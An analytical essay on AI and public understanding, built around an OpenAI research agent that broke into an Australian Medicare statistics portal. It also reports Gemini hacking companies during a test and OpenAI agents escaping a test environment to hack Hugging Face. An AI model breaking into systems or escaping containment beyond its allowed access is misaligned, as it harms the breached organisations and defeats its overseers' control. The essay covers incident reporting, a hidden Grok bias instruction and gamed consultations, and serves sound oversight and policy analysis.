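In June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

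The Australian government seems not to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month.

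The descriptions soon varied. OpenAI wrote that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, but someone who saw only the headline could reasonably think a machine had read her medical history. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) has an AI-generated summary above the article that mentions a breached "health system database". The headline also uses the phrase "health system", so the software probably repeated a vague description rather than inventing one.

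Even the length of OpenAI's delay in telling the government about the breach depends on when one starts counting. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company waited a month, which is right if one counts from when it discovered the breach. Counted from the breach itself, the delay was almost twelve weeks. A sycophantic assistant could give OpenAI's admirers the first figure and its critics the second, and both answers would be accurate.

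Translation could add to the confusion. More than a fifth of Australians speak a language other than English at home, and many languages have separate words for an "agent" that is software, a representative or a spy. A translator that picked the wrong word could leave readers thinking that an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal. Drafting and summarising tools could also cause trouble inside government. If an AI system had condensed OpenAI's email to "vulnerability report, no patient data affected", a busy official might have missed the unusual part, that an AI agent had found the vulnerability by itself.

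Human officials had difficulty with that part anyway. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the government's response, titled *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and concludes that Australia had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks. Because officials weren't sure how novel this case was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

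People's views on what the government should do depend on what they think happened. Someone who believes that OpenAI has her medical records will probably want compensation, while someone who knows that the portal held statistics may care more about making companies report such incidents. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and will consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

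The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify.

It is too early to check whether the new measures work, but outsiders have already had to press for information about the old ones. The government at first published only the review's recommendations, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The emails and texts became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Without these messages, Australians would have had little more than OpenAI's and the government's accounts of their own behaviour.

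### Comparing one incident with another

A single breach may be bad luck, but several similar ones suggest a fault in how companies train or contain their agents. The Medicare breach was one of several. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on that breach and let an outside group investigate.

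Under existing laws, these cases might not appear on any official list. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, under essentially the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

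The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to look into it. Lawyers can argue that the law didn't require a report, because the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

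The policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents mostly from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI companies themselves. It recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons reached a similar view. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the oversight of AI, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous systems.

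These are mostly tasks for specialists, but the definition of a reportable incident also affects what the public can know. If the law counts only deaths and serious damage, a company can truthfully say it has had no reportable incidents, even after its agents have broken into several organisations.

### How divided people are about AI

Americans disagree less about AI than about many other political subjects. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly.

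About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans agreed on both, but Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

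These are ordinary political differences, and people can hold them while still understanding one another. AI also does not seem to have become a partisan issue. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of respondents chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

However, a shared wish to keep AI "under human control" may hide disagreement, just as a group statement that wages should be fair may. One person may want engineers to be able to switch a system off, while another wants elected politicians to decide whether companies may build it. The Medicare agent ran inside a company whose staff could presumably have stopped it at any time if they had known what it was doing. Whether it was under human control depends on which meaning is used. A pollster could learn which meaning people have in mind by describing the case and asking them whether the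 agent was under human control.

Attitudes differ more between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. This difference may come from their experiences with technology or their trust in government rather than from having different facts, but it will make international rules harder to agree on.

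### Learning about AI from the companies that make it

Someone who asks ChatGPT about the Medicare breach gets an account of OpenAI's conduct from OpenAI's own product. Newspapers have a similar conflict of interest when they report on their owners, but every reader gets the same article, and rival papers can point out what it omits. Rivals can't check a chatbot's answer this way because the answer is private.

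A company can change what its chatbot says about the company's owner by adding a line of text to the chatbot's instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. That July, users noticed that a newer version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In both cases, users could see part of how Grok arrived at its answers. A bias that came from training would have been harder for them to detect.

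A chatbot might also favour AI in general. In experiments that Walter Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, language models chose between products, scientific papers and films based on short descriptions. The models preferred options described by a language model, and did so more often than people did. That is a preference for a style of writing rather than for the AI industry, so it is only indirect evidence of how a model would describe an AI company's mistakes.

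A fair test of whether chatbots protect their makers has to allow for some incidents being better known than others. Suppose researchers list 20 embarrassing facts about an OpenAI incident and 20 about a Google one, then ask ChatGPT and Gemini what happened in each. ChatGPT mentions 12 of the facts about OpenAI and 15 of those about Google. This could be favouritism, or the press may have covered Google's incident more thoroughly. But if Gemini mentions 14 facts about OpenAI and 13 about Google, each assistant leaves out two more facts about its own maker than its rival does, which press coverage can't explain. The researchers would need to test many incidents and repeat the questions, since a gap of two facts could easily be chance.

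Few people depend on chatbots for such information yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the coming election. For now, someone who read a slanted answer about the Medicare breach would have heard other accounts to compare it with.

The companies' information advantage is a bigger problem today. PM&C points out that AI developers know the most about what their models do. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent, discovered the breach, and wrote the first description of it. Even a perfectly neutral chatbot could not have told Australians about the breach in July.

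### Sending an agent to discuss AI policy

AI delegates might bring more people into decisions about AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) tested delegates that each interview one person and then argue for that person in a discussion with other agents. All eight researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, one of the companies that AI policies would govern.

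The study's 746 American participants helped divide budgets for AI safety. On privacy, for example, the money could go to consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, reduced data collection or personal ownership of data. Everyone tried three processes in random order. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent represented them, and in the third a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

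People were most satisfied with taking part themselves, which they rated 7.6 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure is consistent with a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. On the ten-point scale, where people compared all three processes directly, the agents closed only (6.9 − 6.1)/(7.6 − 6.1), or about 53 per cent. People rated the agents and direct participation about equally fair.

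Even the "direct" discussion contained only one human, who talked to four AI agents playing invented characters. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer pluralistic agents or a discussion with other people, but none of them had tried the latter in the study. People changed their own budgets more when they took part, by 15.4 percentage points on average compared with 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but it suggests that people learn a little less from a discussion they don't join.

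The agents' influence depended on their instructions. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues scored how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets and subtracted half the total from 100. If Anna wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on four equal shares of 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their total is 20, so Anna's score is 80.

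Agents got closer to what their person wanted when that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the preferred numbers. Telling them to exaggerate the numbers also helped, but less than telling them to state the numbers plainly. Speaking later helped too. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of four other models. Agents told to argue more analytically did no better than those told to rely on stories and emotion.

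This gives an advantage to people who know how to instruct an agent. A lobbyist could test hundreds of prompts before a consultation, while a resident who asked for a brief and friendly agent would lose influence without knowing it. If everyone learned the same tricks, discussions would become longer and less cooperative, and nobody would gain. About 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested this.

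Agents also agreed suspiciously easily when they had nothing to divide. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents drafted written rules for large groups of AI agents, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the participants already agreed. The researchers then added budgets to force conflict. Real policy includes budgets too, but much of it is written rules, and agents might agree on wording that the people they represent would have disputed.

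Anthis and colleagues suggest that pluralistic agents could discuss confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would pose a particular problem for oversight, because Anna's agent might accept weaker safety rules for a reason she isn't allowed to see. She couldn't tell whether the reason was good or the agent had given in too easily. When a court hears secret evidence, the parties at least know who the judge is and can appeal the ruling.

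### Comments that nobody may have written

Regulators often ask the public to comment on proposed rules, and AI has made comments easy to produce. Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District received more than 20,000 comments against proposed clean-air rules. Its board then rejected the rules 7 to 5, as Canary Media reports. The Los Angeles Times later revealed that many of the comments came through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI.

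The agency's staff had been suspicious and contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. At least three said they had not written to the agency and knew nothing about the messages, according to CleanTechnica (2026), which published a call by environmental groups for a criminal investigation. CiviClick's chief executive, quoted in Government Technology, instead described laborious outreach to more than half a million people. The denials suggest that someone used people's names without permission, but they don't show how often. No one can show that the comments changed the outcome, although two switched votes would have reversed it.

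Bots can flood a public consultation without using AI-written text. In October 2023, the British government consulted the public on smoking and disposable vapes. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the responses came from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that all 90,835 of these bot responses consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and nearly all answered exactly three questions. A simple script could have produced them, although the Guardian described the bots as AI. The health department excluded the bot responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

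Comment counts can mislead even without bots. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that until September 2026 anyone who attached a file to a comment on an American federal rule could say that it represented up to 999,999 people. Regulations.gov added that number to the public total. In one case reporters cited 500,000 comments when the true number was about 164,000.

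Many real people also use AI to write to the authorities, which creates a different problem. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes an Irish office that now takes appeals only by post or through its website, after receiving long AI-generated submissions with errors and irrelevant material. One official worried that staff could miss the point of such an appeal. In Britain, a senior caseworker in the Labour Party estimated that AI had helped to write half of the emails the party received, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Researchers call the practice of swamping public bodies with AI-generated requests "agentic flooding".

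Software can't reliably separate false comments from honest ones. Officials used to find mass campaigns by looking for nearly identical text, but *DOCKET* (2026), a project that collects comments on American federal rules, notes that AI rewrites now defeat this method. Studies cited in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found that people recognise AI-generated text little better than chance. Automatic detectors are vulnerable to paraphrasing and translation, and *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) adds that they can wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others.

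Detecting AI-written text would not show which comments are genuine in any case. A nurse who asks a chatbot to turn her notes into formal English is still sending a genuine comment, and a lobbyist can fake one without AI by typing a letter and signing it with a stranger's name. Regulators would do better to check that the named senders exist and agree with the comments, as the air district did with its sample. They could also consider the reasons given in comments rather than count comments as votes. Extra copies of an argument would then add nothing, so campaigns would gain little by sending them.

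Some officials also use AI. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports concern that AI could make American agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. If AI writes the comments, sorts them and drafts the agency's reply, a rule on AI could go through a whole consultation without anyone weighing the arguments.

### The case for partly separate publics

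Separate publics can also help oversight, because people who all rely on the same source will miss the same things. Suppose that five groups follow AI through different media, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault. If they notice it independently, the chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If all five read the same summary, the chance is only 30 per cent.

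The philosopher Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse and inclusive group can make better decisions than a smaller group of experts, because its members approach a problem in different ways. Jonathan Benson replies that diversity helps less as problems become larger and more complex. This objection is serious for AI, because many of its failures are hard to recognise without technical knowledge.

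Too much contact can also end a debate too early. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists testing two methods without knowing which was better. Groups with fewer links between members took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often, because a misleading early result didn't turn everyone against that method at once. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found this advantage only in a narrow range of conditions, when the problem is especially hard. Oversight of AI may be such a problem, but the simulations can't establish that.

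Separate groups also raise more false alarms. If each of the five groups has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a harmless system is dangerous, the chance that at least one group makes this mistake is about 23 per cent. Somebody has to sort the real discoveries from the mistakes and persuade the other groups of the result. This requires shared records and enough common vocabulary to describe what went wrong.

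The argument for diversity is therefore strongest for noticing harms, because researchers, foreign regulators, hacked companies and the AI companies' own staff are all likely to see different things. It is weakest for authorising action, since a parliament can't pass a separate law for each account of the same breach. AI intermediaries would help if they let these groups keep their own interests and sources while passing discoveries from one to another. Personalised assistants that all ran on one company's model might instead leave everyone with the same blind spots while giving each person a different account of events.

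### Which safeguards would help

The easiest safeguard is to link every translation, summary or rewritten message to its original. Most readers won't follow the link, but a few can check on behalf of the rest if everyone sees the same version. Hardly anyone will read 100 pages of emails about the Medicare breach, but one journalist who did could correct the story for thousands of readers. This works poorly for personalised summaries, which differ between readers, and it does little for people who can't read the original language unless bilingual readers publish what they find.

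The EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure. Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, although an amendment gave companies with generative systems already on the market a few more months to comply with one of them. Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and mark generated content in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest have to say that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

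These duties leave out much of what AI intermediaries do. A private citizen who sends an AI-drafted comment to a regulator doesn't have to disclose that AI drafted it. The marking rule also exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's text. However, in one of the studies of AI writing, a model instructed to fix only the grammar reversed a student's argument. Neither the student nor the company would necessarily notice that the exemption no longer applied.

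Disclosure also doesn't tell readers what changed. A "translated by AI" label can't show that the software guessed the subject of a sentence. When researchers warned people about a biased writing assistant, it still shifted their opinions. For translations and summaries, a link to the original is more useful than a label. Labels are more useful for AI delegates, because the other party needs to know that no human is listening.

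A common record of AI incidents in many languages would make them easier to describe and compare. Each entry could state what the system did, what data it reached, when the company found out, and whom it told. Dates need care. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so careless records could list one breach as two. Short entries with fixed headings are also easy to translate and check. If a regulator published 200 entries of 300 words each a year in 24 languages, it would have to translate each entry into 23 languages, or 1.38 million words in total. At an assumed price of 10 cents a word, human translation would cost about €138,000 a year, less than a tenth of the cost of one EU citizens' panel.

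Such a record can only include incidents that somebody reports. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories, so the Medicare breach would not have appeared in them until September. A shared record therefore depends on the mandatory reporting that Australia plans and GovAI recommends, including reports of near misses. Companies will have good reason to withhold some details, such as a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. The record could show that a detail is missing and when the company has to supply it.

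None of these measures shows whether people understand the same thing. Governments or universities could test this after major incidents by interviewing people without their assistants. They might ask whether the Medicare agent had taken patient records, who discovered the breach, and what a supporter and an opponent of the new law would each say about it. A survey of two groups of 1,000 people each could detect a difference of about 4 or 5 percentage points in the share who answered correctly. Many people would do badly, as they do in surveys about politics unrelated to AI. For comparison, researchers would therefore need results from before most people relied on assistants, so the surveys would have to start soon.
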